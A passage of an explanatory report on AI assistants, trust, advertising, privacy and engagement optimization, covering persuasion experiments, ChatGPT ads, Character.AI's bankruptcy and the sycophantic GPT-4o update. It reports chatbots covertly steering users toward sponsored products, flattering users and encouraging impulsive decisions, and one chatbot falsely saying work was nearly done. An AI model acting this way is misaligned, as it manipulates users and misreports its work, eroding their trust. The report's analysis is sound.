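| Yazan and colleagues | 407 | Work, studies, hobbies | About 7 points less persuasion in a neutral tone |
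| Rahman and colleagues | 240 | Age, job, income, household, values | 24 percentage points more people changed their ranking |

Some studies that seem to favor personalization don't isolate its effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. But the chatbot personalized every conversation, so a chatbot that didn't might have done just as well. In another study, an AI that knew people's demographic details changed their minds more often than human debaters did. That comparison alone can't separate the effect of the details from other differences between the AI and the humans.

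Yazan and colleagues describe a case where a better comparison changed the conclusion. Three experiments on political persuasion by Lin and colleagues suggested that personalization was the most effective strategy. Lin and colleagues then ran a fourth experiment with a control group that received untailored answers, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

Personalization has raised trust in some earlier research. For example, people trusted a recommendation system more when it found products that matched what they wanted, and an assistant more when it shared their opinions. In both cases, personalization changed what the system recommended or said. Remembering details about a user may therefore increase trust if it makes answers more useful, but just mentioning their job probably won't.

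### Feeling more capable

Trust ratings may also miss much of what keeps people using assistants. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* that people's use of AI depends more on what they feel it does for them than on how reliable they think it is.

The study covers more than perceived agency, a user's sense of being in control of an exchange. It defines agency as the ability to take meaningful action that shapes the world around you. For example, a parent in Singapore no longer felt "out of control" when dealing with services for an autistic son, because AI had helped work out what to ask the clinicians.

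The researchers studied 51 people between April and July 2025: 18 in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin. The main participants all used a chatbot daily, usually ChatGPT. They recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes or offices. The researchers also interviewed four participants in each city together with a friend or relative. They later spoke again to 12 people across the three cities.

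Most participants felt that AI had made them more capable, and errors rarely made those people use it less. A chatbot told one business owner, whom the researchers call Rhonda, that it would make her a presentation for investors. It said several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her escape a religious cult.

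AI gave a medical student investment advice based on a made-up figure. He laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." He was relying on AI without trusting it. Similarly, in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it.

However, the study can't show that errors seldom drive people away, because the researchers recruited only daily users and would have missed anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad mistake. The sample was also small and made up of keen early adopters, and people can be wrong about why they do things. Several of the researchers work at Google, whose Jigsaw unit paid for the study.

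Participants with unpredictable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains in agency. One woman, who had several jobs and had recently lost a parent, called her chatbot her "advisor" and "big sister". A teacher with plenty of friends and interests used his mainly for lesson plans and paperwork. Some confident people with fairly stable lives felt no gain, so the appeal may depend as much on people's circumstances as on the assistant.

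### Is the user really in control?

Someone using an assistant chooses the subject and can interrupt or leave at any time. But the assistant chooses which facts come first, what to leave out and what to suggest next. Suppose a user asks whether to accept a job. If the assistant starts with the salary, leaves out the commute and ends by offering to write the acceptance letter, it has pushed the user toward accepting, even if everything it wrote was true.

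Rahman and colleagues' experiment supports this objection. They instructed the AI to remind people periodically that the decision was theirs and never to ask them to revise their rankings. It could use only company facts that participants also had. It began with the case for stocks it ranked higher than the participant did and the main risk of the participant's favorite. Every group got this treatment, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reminders or the order of the facts mattered. It does show that personal framing can change decisions even when the evidence and the recommendation stay the same. Participants' awareness of the AI's influence was not enough to prevent it.

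Asking the questions doesn't guarantee control either. Yazan and colleagues gave participants a list of questions and encouraged them to add their own, but had instructed the assistant to present only arguments against the experts. Participants could feel they were investigating the issue thoroughly while hearing only one side.

Still, some of the control is real. A user can ask for the best argument on the other side, or take the same question to a different assistant. A salesman in Beacock and colleagues' study switched to DeepSeek when ChatGPT got stuck. Another participant kept revising her work emails with ChatGPT because she believed it always wrote better than she could. The researchers found that people with more confidence in their own judgment were more likely to stop and start again. An assistant therefore gives people more ways to control what they see than a feed does, but people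 who tend to defer to it may be less likely to use them.

Many users have doubts about this themselves. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports on an Elon University survey of American adults from May 2026. Of those who used chatbots, 39% said they were growing too dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. The share who were actually manipulated could be higher or lower, since people may not notice manipulation when it works and may sometimes suspect it wrongly. Most users also reported benefits, such as help with learning.

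Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains people feel may be illusory or may undermine skills they will need later. One of their participants had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. Others pointed to real events, such as a pay rise or a new career as a DJ, but the researchers couldn't establish that AI had caused them.

### A sense of privacy

Talking to an assistant can also feel private. According to Knight Foundation's *Young People and the Future of Free Expression* (2026), which summarizes surveys with the polling company Ipsos, young Americans feel most free to express themselves at home and, increasingly, with AI chatbots, and least free in places such as classrooms and workplaces.

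The most quoted figure comes from the survey of high school students, in which 48% of those who used chatbots felt freer to speak to them than to the people in their lives. Werdmuller (2026) reports this under the headline *Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives*, but feeling free to speak to a chatbot is not the same as trusting it. Teenagers might tell a chatbot about a crush because it can't tell their classmates, without believing its advice or trusting its maker. The figure also compares chatbots with people the students know, so it doesn't show that they trust chatbots more than social media feeds.

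The figure does matter for trust in a narrower sense, because anyone who confides in a chatbot depends on its maker not to misuse what they say, even if they haven't thought about it. Werdmuller attributes the feeling of freedom to a belief that AI won't judge, and says it was stronger among young people from low-income backgrounds.

Some children who use chatbots may have few alternatives. GeekWire reports that one in eight say they use them because they have no one else to talk to. Among vulnerable children, the share is nearly one in four. *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that many young people also ask chatbots for guidance after confusing or harmful experiences online, including sexual ones. For a child who is afraid of how adults will react, a private conversation with a chatbot could be a useful first step toward help or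 could replace it.

Young people are open with chatbots but still care about privacy. Knight Foundation's *The Future of the First Amendment* (2026) reports a separate survey of 1,051 Americans aged 18 to 29. Respondents considered the privacy of their personal data a priority, and their most common reason for holding back opinions was to keep their views private. About one in four feared consequences such as being "canceled" when around classmates, professors or colleagues. Those people may see what they post on a feed, but aren't present in a conversation with a chatbot.

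But a chat is private only from people the user knows. Werdmuller points out that companies may be able to analyze the conversations and train models on them, and some companies also use chats to target ads. These uses depend on the product, its terms and the user's settings, none of which are visible in the chat. A teenager who uses a chatbot to keep something from people they know may not realize that the company might have access to it.

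People who feel free to speak also reveal more information that an assistant can use to personalize its responses. Rahman and colleagues needed a questionnaire to learn their participants' ages, incomes, living arrangements and values. An assistant with memory could learn much the same from a few months of ordinary conversation, along with fears and family quarrels that few people would put on a form.

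## Do assistants face the same commercial pressures as feeds?

How a company makes money partly determines what it does with the things people tell its assistant. Companies that sell assistants have less reason than feed companies to want people to spend hours on their products, because they have to pay for the computing power behind every answer. Advertising can reverse that incentive, and ChatGPT has carried ads since February 2026.

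### What a heavy user is worth

A feed company sells its users' attention to advertisers. Users write most of the posts for free, and showing someone one more post costs very little, so almost all the money from one more ad is profit. An assistant company, by contrast, has to generate each answer on expensive chips.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an answer costs 1 cent to produce and users pay a flat subscription of $20 a month. Each answer then reduces the company's profit on a user by 1 cent, and that profit reaches zero at 2,000 answers a month, or about 67 a day. With ads instead of a subscription, each answer adds its ad revenue minus its 1 cent cost to the profit.

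| Answers per month | Subscription of $20 | Ads earning 0.5 cents per answer | Ads earning 1.5 cents per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | +$17 | −$1.50 | +$1.50 |
| 2,000 | $0 | −$10 | +$10 |
| 3,000 | −$10 | −$15 | +$15 |

A user who asks for 3,000 answers is the least profitable kind of subscriber, because each answer adds to the company's costs but not to the subscription fee. With ads that earn more than the answers cost, the same user becomes the most profitable kind. If ads earn less than the answers cost, the company loses money on everyone who doesn't pay, and loses the most on the heaviest users.

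A subscription business still has a reason to encourage regular visits, though not long ones. Its most profitable customers pay every month and use the product little, but people who hardly use a product tend to cancel it. Business customers often pay for each use, which makes extra use profitable, but they also see the bill and can ask what they got for it.

If cheaper computing cut the cost of an answer from 1 cent to 0.3 cents, an answer that earns 0.5 cents from ads would make a profit instead of a loss, and the company would gain from every additional question. The cost of answers therefore protects users from a feed's incentives only while it exceeds what ads earn.

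### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, with logged-in adult users in the United States on the Free tier or Go, a cheap subscription. The more expensive plans have no ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, free users can also turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day, so ad revenue in effect funds answers.

ChatGPT's ad business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on August 31 that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year and that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers were using the system and it covered 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives the latest figure from OpenAI's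 chief financial officer, a rate of $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. That rate may not last, because Cyber Monday is a peak for online shopping.

Even $3 billion is only about $3 a year for each weekly user, while Facebook's $86 billion in 2020 was about $30 for each of its nearly three billion users. The comparison is rough, since many ChatGPT users never see an ad, but it suggests how much room OpenAI may think it has to grow. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that ad agencies had complained on LinkedIn of poor results days before the August announcement. OpenAI could improve its ads by learning more about users or by making the ads harder to miss.

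OpenAI states that ads do not influence its assistant's answers, and it labels them as sponsored and keeps them visually separate. It chooses ads based partly on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that infers what the user wants over several messages, followed by an auction that determines which ad appears.

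OpenAI does not give advertisers users' conversations, but The Keyword reports that it shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners and receives purchase records from advertisers to measure whether ads worked. Marketing cookies are on by default for free users, who can opt out.

Ads in ChatGPT create a slightly different incentive from ads in a feed, because they give OpenAI a reason to want conversations about buying things as well as longer conversations. OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. An answer about kitchen tiles is presumably worth far more to advertisers than an answer about grief.

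### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would not carry ads. The company's *Claude is a space to think* rules out sponsored links next to conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users didn't ask for. It gives the example of a user who can't sleep, where an assistant without ads needs to consider only what might be causing the problem, while one with ads also has a reason to consider whether it could sell the user something.

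Anthropic objects even to ads that don't affect the assistant's answers, because they would give the company a reason to maximize how long people spend and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation may be short. It also argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once revenue targets depend on advertising. OpenAI's rules don't directly address this second argument, since they describe how the company treats ads now.

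But Anthropic has a commercial interest in contrasting itself with its competitor. It earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it gives up less by refusing ads than a company with a billion weekly users would. Its no-ads policy is also only a promise, and Anthropic says it will be open about its reasons if it ever needs to revisit it.

Google earns most of its revenue from ads and already places them alongside AI-written answers in its search engine. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, said there were no plans to put ads in the Gemini app. Google can wait because its other products fund Gemini.

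Meta can profit from conversations with its assistant without showing ads in them. In October 2025 it announced that it would use what people say to Meta AI to help choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, though it excluded sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics from ad targeting. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking may later see ads for boots in their feed. The assistant and the feed belong to the same advertising business, so even a user who trusts the assistant's answers completely may be helping Meta choose what appears in the feed.

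### When the answer itself does the selling

OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of answers matters because assistants are very good at selling. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalog. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine that moved sponsored books up the results. Others used a chatbot, running on one of five leading models, that either just listed sponsored books first or was instructed to persuade people to choose them.

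The last column of the table shows, on average, what share of the books people named as promoted were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| Form of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
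| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants choosing at random would have picked sponsored books 20% of the time. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no clear difference when the chatbot described every book neutrally, but the share jumped when it argued for the sponsored books. ChatGPT's ads, as OpenAI describes them, are closer to the neutral condition, so the experiment doesn't show that they manipulate anyone. It does show how much a company could gain by dropping the rule, and that few users would notice, since only 22% reported any bias when the chatbot was persuading them without labels.

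The warning and labels did not significantly reduce persuasion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may not have connected a "Sponsored" label with bias in the chatbot itself. By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. That experiment, with about 1,500 people, concerned public policy, where people may be warier than when choosing a novel. The disclosure also described the chatbot's intent, whereas a label on a book describes the book.

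After the task, Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their book or take $1 instead, then told them which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. Between 30% and 39% first kept the book. That share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by a negligible 1.2 points in the search group. So roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book in the persuasion groups changed their minds, and most still kept the book they had been steered toward. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the sponsorship labels throughout.

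This is the closest available measure of what happens to trust after people learn of steering, but it is a rough one. It shows how people felt about a cheap book, and someone might happily keep the book but never again ask that chatbot which one to buy. The researchers also revealed the steering themselves, politely and at once, whereas a newspaper might reveal a company's secret product placement after two years.

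*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 65% considered ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% considered them acceptable. Hidden influence was a common worry. The survey was tiny and took place before ChatGPT had ads, and people often put up with things they have called unacceptable.

Companies may also be tempted to make ad labels less visible. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how well people like ads in AI answers, points out that an ad within an answer may read smoothly until a label marks it as sponsored, and may then feel intrusive. A company that tunes its product by user ratings could therefore find that less visible labels get higher ratings.

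Suspicious users can reduce sponsored recommendations by adding a short request to their prompt, such as asking for a table. Earlier research found that most of 23 leading models, when encouraged to by their operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of this work on 12 models and tested such requests. The best one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But users have to think of asking, and most of Salvi and colleagues' participants suspected nothing.

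### Character.AI and the price of two hours a day

Character.AI is a companion service where people talk to AI characters that act as friends, therapists or romantic partners. It had the level of engagement that feed companies want. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, cites the chief executive's sworn declaration that the service had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026.

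In August, Character.ai took in $5.3 million, of which $2.8 million came from subscriptions and about $2.5 million from ads, which it had introduced in mid-2025. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Computing alone cost $56.1 million from January to August, or about $7 million a month, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

Those numbers imply that computing cost about 58 cents per user per month, while ads brought in about 21 cents. If all 12 million people spent two hours there every day, an hour of conversation cost about 1 cent to run and earned about a third of a cent from ads. More conversation with people who didn't subscribe probably increased the losses, as in the middle column of the invented example.

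Character.ai blamed its bankruptcy on legal and regulatory trouble as well as operating costs. Families had sued it over teenagers' suicides, and it had stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s. But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company said its business was unsustainable even without the legal problems. Computing and about $2.5 million a month in salaries and benefits alone came to nearly twice its revenue.

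Koebler's headline is too strong, though. Character.AI's computing bill fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million a month in 2025, partly because the company moved to cheaper chips and adapted other developers' open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Revenue across the market was also growing: companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier. A company with lower costs or more valuable ads could make money from the same two hours.

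The bankruptcy also put users' private chats up for sale. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, reports that 42 attorneys general opposed the planned auction, which covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The chats included discussions of self-harm and eating disorders with "therapist" characters. The company had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The attorneys general argued that the sale would break that promise, and that the deal would not require the buyer to follow the policy or honor requests to delete data.

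The Justice Department's bankruptcy official and 39 states asked for an independent privacy ombudsman in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The company replied that its policy allowed it to transfer data along with the business. In late October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

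The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered little reassurance. It was formed on November 13, and Character.AI chose it as lead bidder the next day. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge made the company reveal who was behind it, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors.

Smirks and Pangs won the December auction. Character.AI's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Character.AI insists that it is not selling to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running and users will keep their chat histories.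 It has excluded the accounts and data of under-18s from the sale, which meets the most serious objection. The court still has to approve the deal, at a hearing set for December 7 and 8.

Adults who confided in a character before the bankruptcy could not have known who would eventually hold the transcript. Even those who judged the company's intentions correctly could not have judged the intentions of a later owner. Large assistant companies are much less likely to go bankrupt soon, but they can also change owners or policies, and they hold far more conversations.

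### Does distrust of a feed carry over to its assistant?

Snapchat put a chatbot called My AI inside its messaging app, so it is a good place to look for distrust of a chatbot that began as distrust of the platform. In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) asked 27 Swedish and Norwegian Snapchat users aged 18 to 30 to use My AI for four weeks in 2024 and surveyed them three times.

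Some participants found My AI easier to start using because it was part of Snapchat, an app they knew. Others saw Snapchat as a commercial platform and suspected that My AI was there to increase its profits. One complained about the adverts it kept sending: "It's shoving in my face that it's all about earning money". Nearly everyone was unsure what data My AI collected, and many limited what they told it.

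The suspicion was mostly about motives. Most participants thought My AI could help with everyday matters, and one praised its carbonara recipe. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, Snapchat's reputation seems to have affected belief in benevolence and integrity more than ability, although many also doubted the chatbot's facts because it gave no sources.

The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and did not compare My AI with the same chatbot outside Snapchat, so they can't tell how much of the distrust came from the platform. Meta AI's poor ratings in Morning Consult's tracking fit the idea that distrust of a company carries over to its assistant, but Gemini's better ratings don't. Distrust probably carries over when people already associate the company with misusing data, and when something in the assistant, such as an advert, reminds them of it.

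### Customers, investors and memory

Paying customers give assistant companies an incentive to treat users well, which feed companies mostly lack. A feed's users have no subscription to cancel, and leaving means losing touch with people who stay. An assistant works just as well if none of the user's friends have it, so someone who dislikes the ads can try a competitor the same day. Business customers have even more power, because a single contract may cover thousands of people.

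However, OpenAI shows ads only to people who pay little or nothing, not to the higher-paying customers whose cancellations would hurt it most. When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses ad revenue, but only a few dollars a year.

Investors push AI companies to increase revenue. Salvi and colleagues note that companies now experimenting with ads in chat had called them "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion* (2026), from the newsletter The Business Index, attributes the second phrase to Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and reports that the company is considering a stock market listing in 2027. If it lists, shareholders would expect ad revenue to keep growing, which can come from more users, more ads or more effective ads. OpenAI already has a billion weekly users, so showing more ads or making them more effective will become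 more tempting.

Assistants are about equally easy to use at first, but memory makes switching harder over time. After a year, an assistant may have stored details about the user's medication, their boss's temper and a half-finished business plan, all of which the user would have to give a competitor again. The user could ask for a summary and paste it into another assistant, but it would leave things out. OpenAI also uses these stored conversations to help choose ads, so it can earn more from people the longer they stay.

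## How does optimizing for engagement enter an assistant?

Commercial pressure affects an assistant's answers when the company develops the product using some measure of how much people like or use it. During training, the company can reward the kinds of answers users like. Before a launch, it can compare several finished versions and release the one people come back to most. At any time, it can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and keep whichever wording increases use.

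An assistant can end up optimized for engagement even if nobody intends to make it flattering or habit-forming. The people building it may only want to know which answers users find helpful, and users' reactions are the easiest evidence to collect.

### How much weight should approval get?

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether their business plan is any good. A candid answer explains the plan's main flaw, and a flattering one praises the plan. The company scores each answer from 0 to 1 for quality and for how likely the user is to approve of it (all the numbers are invented):

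| Answer | Quality | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If approval has weight *w* and quality has weight 1 − *w*, the total scores are

candid: 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.9 − 0.4*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.7*w* is greater than 0.3, or when *w* exceeds about 0.43. At a weight of 0.40, the candid answer still leads by 0.74 to 0.72, but at 0.45 it trails by 0.72 to 0.735. A small change in the weight can therefore reverse which kind of answer training makes more likely. In practice the shift is more gradual, because training covers a huge number of prompts, each with its own threshold.

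Several harmless-looking changes can also combine to favor flattery, even if none would be enough alone. Suppose quality has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of 0.5. Approval then makes up a third of the total weight, and the candid answer scores higher. Another team then adds a second signal, also weighted 0.5, that happens to favor the same flattering answers. Together the two signals make up half the total weight, and the flattering answer scores higher.

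*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind that Meta ran on its assistant, Meta AI. Meta trained one model to predict which replies users would mark with a heart emoji, then used those predictions as a reward signal for training another. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout, while the weight on predicted hearts varied. The table compares two of the resulting models with a third trained with no weight on hearts.

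| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Fell slightly | Fell |
| 0.3 | +28% | Fell further | Fell by a similar amount |

These weights aren't directly comparable with the invented ones, because Meta applied each reward to its own set of prompts instead of adding up three scores for every answer. But the tradeoff is the same. Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as maintained, although both scores fell. They preferred the model with the smaller weight.

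The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. When hearts counted for too much, the model started adding repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation on a good note, so a warm goodbye can attract hearts without helping anyone. The predictor also gave some correct refusals low scores, since people seldom reward an assistant for turning them down. The team relied on the safety reward to correct for this.

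Users put hearts on only about one reply in a thousand. A 28% increase raises that to roughly 1.3 in a thousand, so the assistant's manner changed for everyone based on very few reactions.

Meta chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. New users who marked a ten-percentage-point larger share of replies with a heart on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. That is the difference between a 40% chance of staying and a chance of about 42%. The researchers controlled for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but people who already like a product may both give more hearts and come back more, so getting a user to give more hearts won't necessarily make that user stay.

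### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose that April's update. Engineers made many versions of the model with slightly different recipes, narrowed them down to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

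HH combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had a reasonable case for adding the signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before a launch, experienced staff also talk to a new version to see how it behaves, which the company calls a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It tried too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the team had only an impression to weigh against good test scores and happy users, and the company decided to launch.

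The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote a week later that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company knew more about what was wrong than its account suggests.

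The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one of them asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The update also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, which is more serious than bad business advice. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

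OpenAI concluded that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This matches the invented example, where a second signal changes the outcome. The employees said more simply that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI also found cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally does so.

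The rollback did not solve the problem, because the restored version, GG, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. But GG was also better at math, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. Users and the company both choose between whole models, so an unwelcome trait can survive because it comes with something valuable. OpenAI released a less flattering default, GPT-5, in August.

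OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether training on user approval was new. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the earlier, shorter account, describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of teaching its models and blames too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account says the April update added them. A Wall Street Journal report, in passages quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, suggests that a related practice was already well established. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

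Prerelease versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these choices did not do much better on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the method because users liked GPT-4o so much, although some colleagues warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. So even if thumbs ratings were new in April, training on users' preferences may not have been. In that case, the update took too far an approach the company had been using for some time, and removing only the thumbs data would have left most of the cause in place.

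### Does coming back show that an assistant is useful?

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial. Researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive it was, and some asked why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

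OpenAI defends this measure in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks how many people come back each day, week or month, as a sign of whether they find ChatGPT useful. OpenAI believes its goals match the user's because someone who gets real help will want more of it and eventually subscribe.

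This argument has considerable merit. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, impulse can prolong a session, but the user's reflective self decides whether to open the app. Return visits are therefore better evidence of value than session length. Some of the changes that brought ChatGPT's users back were also plainly useful. In an interview transcribed in BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), Turley credits web search and personalization with making people return more. ChatGPT had been mainly a work tool, used less at weekends and in summer, and search gave people more everyday reasons to open it.

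HH is a counterexample. People were more likely to return to it each day, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. Flattery, like usefulness, can bring people back, at least for the length of an A/B test.

Those users might have tired of the flattery later, and Turley's preferred measure would be more likely to reveal that. He told BG2Pod that no single number can capture whether ChatGPT helps people with their goals, but when the interviewer asked him to divide 100 points among the usual measures, he put them all on long-term retention, meaning whether enough people come back in three months. But a company choosing between two versions this week can't wait three months. Han and colleagues found that very long-term signals such as retention can also be much harder to predict than immediate reactions. Flattery most easily affects the measures that are quickest to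 use in development. A three-month return rate also doesn't distinguish people whom the assistant has helped from people who have come to depend on it.

In October 2025, two months after OpenAI published its defense, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. He wrote that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

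Suppose 100 people each use an assistant two days a week, so about 29 of them use it on an average day. That number rises 5%, to 30, if the company attracts five more people with the same habits or if the original 100 use the assistant 2.1 days a week instead of 2. The first means that the assistant is useful to more people. The second might mean that it has become useful for more things, or just that people have got into the habit of opening it. A target for daily users counts all of these equally. Someone who gets excellent help with a tax return and has no reason to come back until next year adds little to the count.

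The pressure grew in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Training on such signals had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but it had also greatly increased daily use, which one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump". Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now have the benefits.

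Altman also wrote in his memo that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena", as quoted by Tangermann in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. LM Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A high position is good publicity, so a company has a reason to choose the version of its model that wins the most votes. But a voter who picks the more appealing answer on the spot may be no better able to check it than a user who clicks a thumbs-up.

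None of this proves that OpenAI went back to training flattering models. User signals can also show that answers are too long or that the assistant keeps misunderstanding a common request. In March 2026, Turley told BG2Pod that the company had improved its recent models by collecting user feedback and methodically addressing it, which could mean fixing specific complaints rather than rewarding approval. The company has changed its launch rules so that a problem like HH's can block a release. But OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* still cites record numbers of daily and weekly users as evidence of growth.

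### How Meta predicts return visits

Meta has published two detailed accounts of how it optimizes chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These characters are closer to companions than to a general assistant, and the paper openly states that the goal is engagement. It compares engagement to a mountain whose shape the developers can't see, and each new model to a step uphill.

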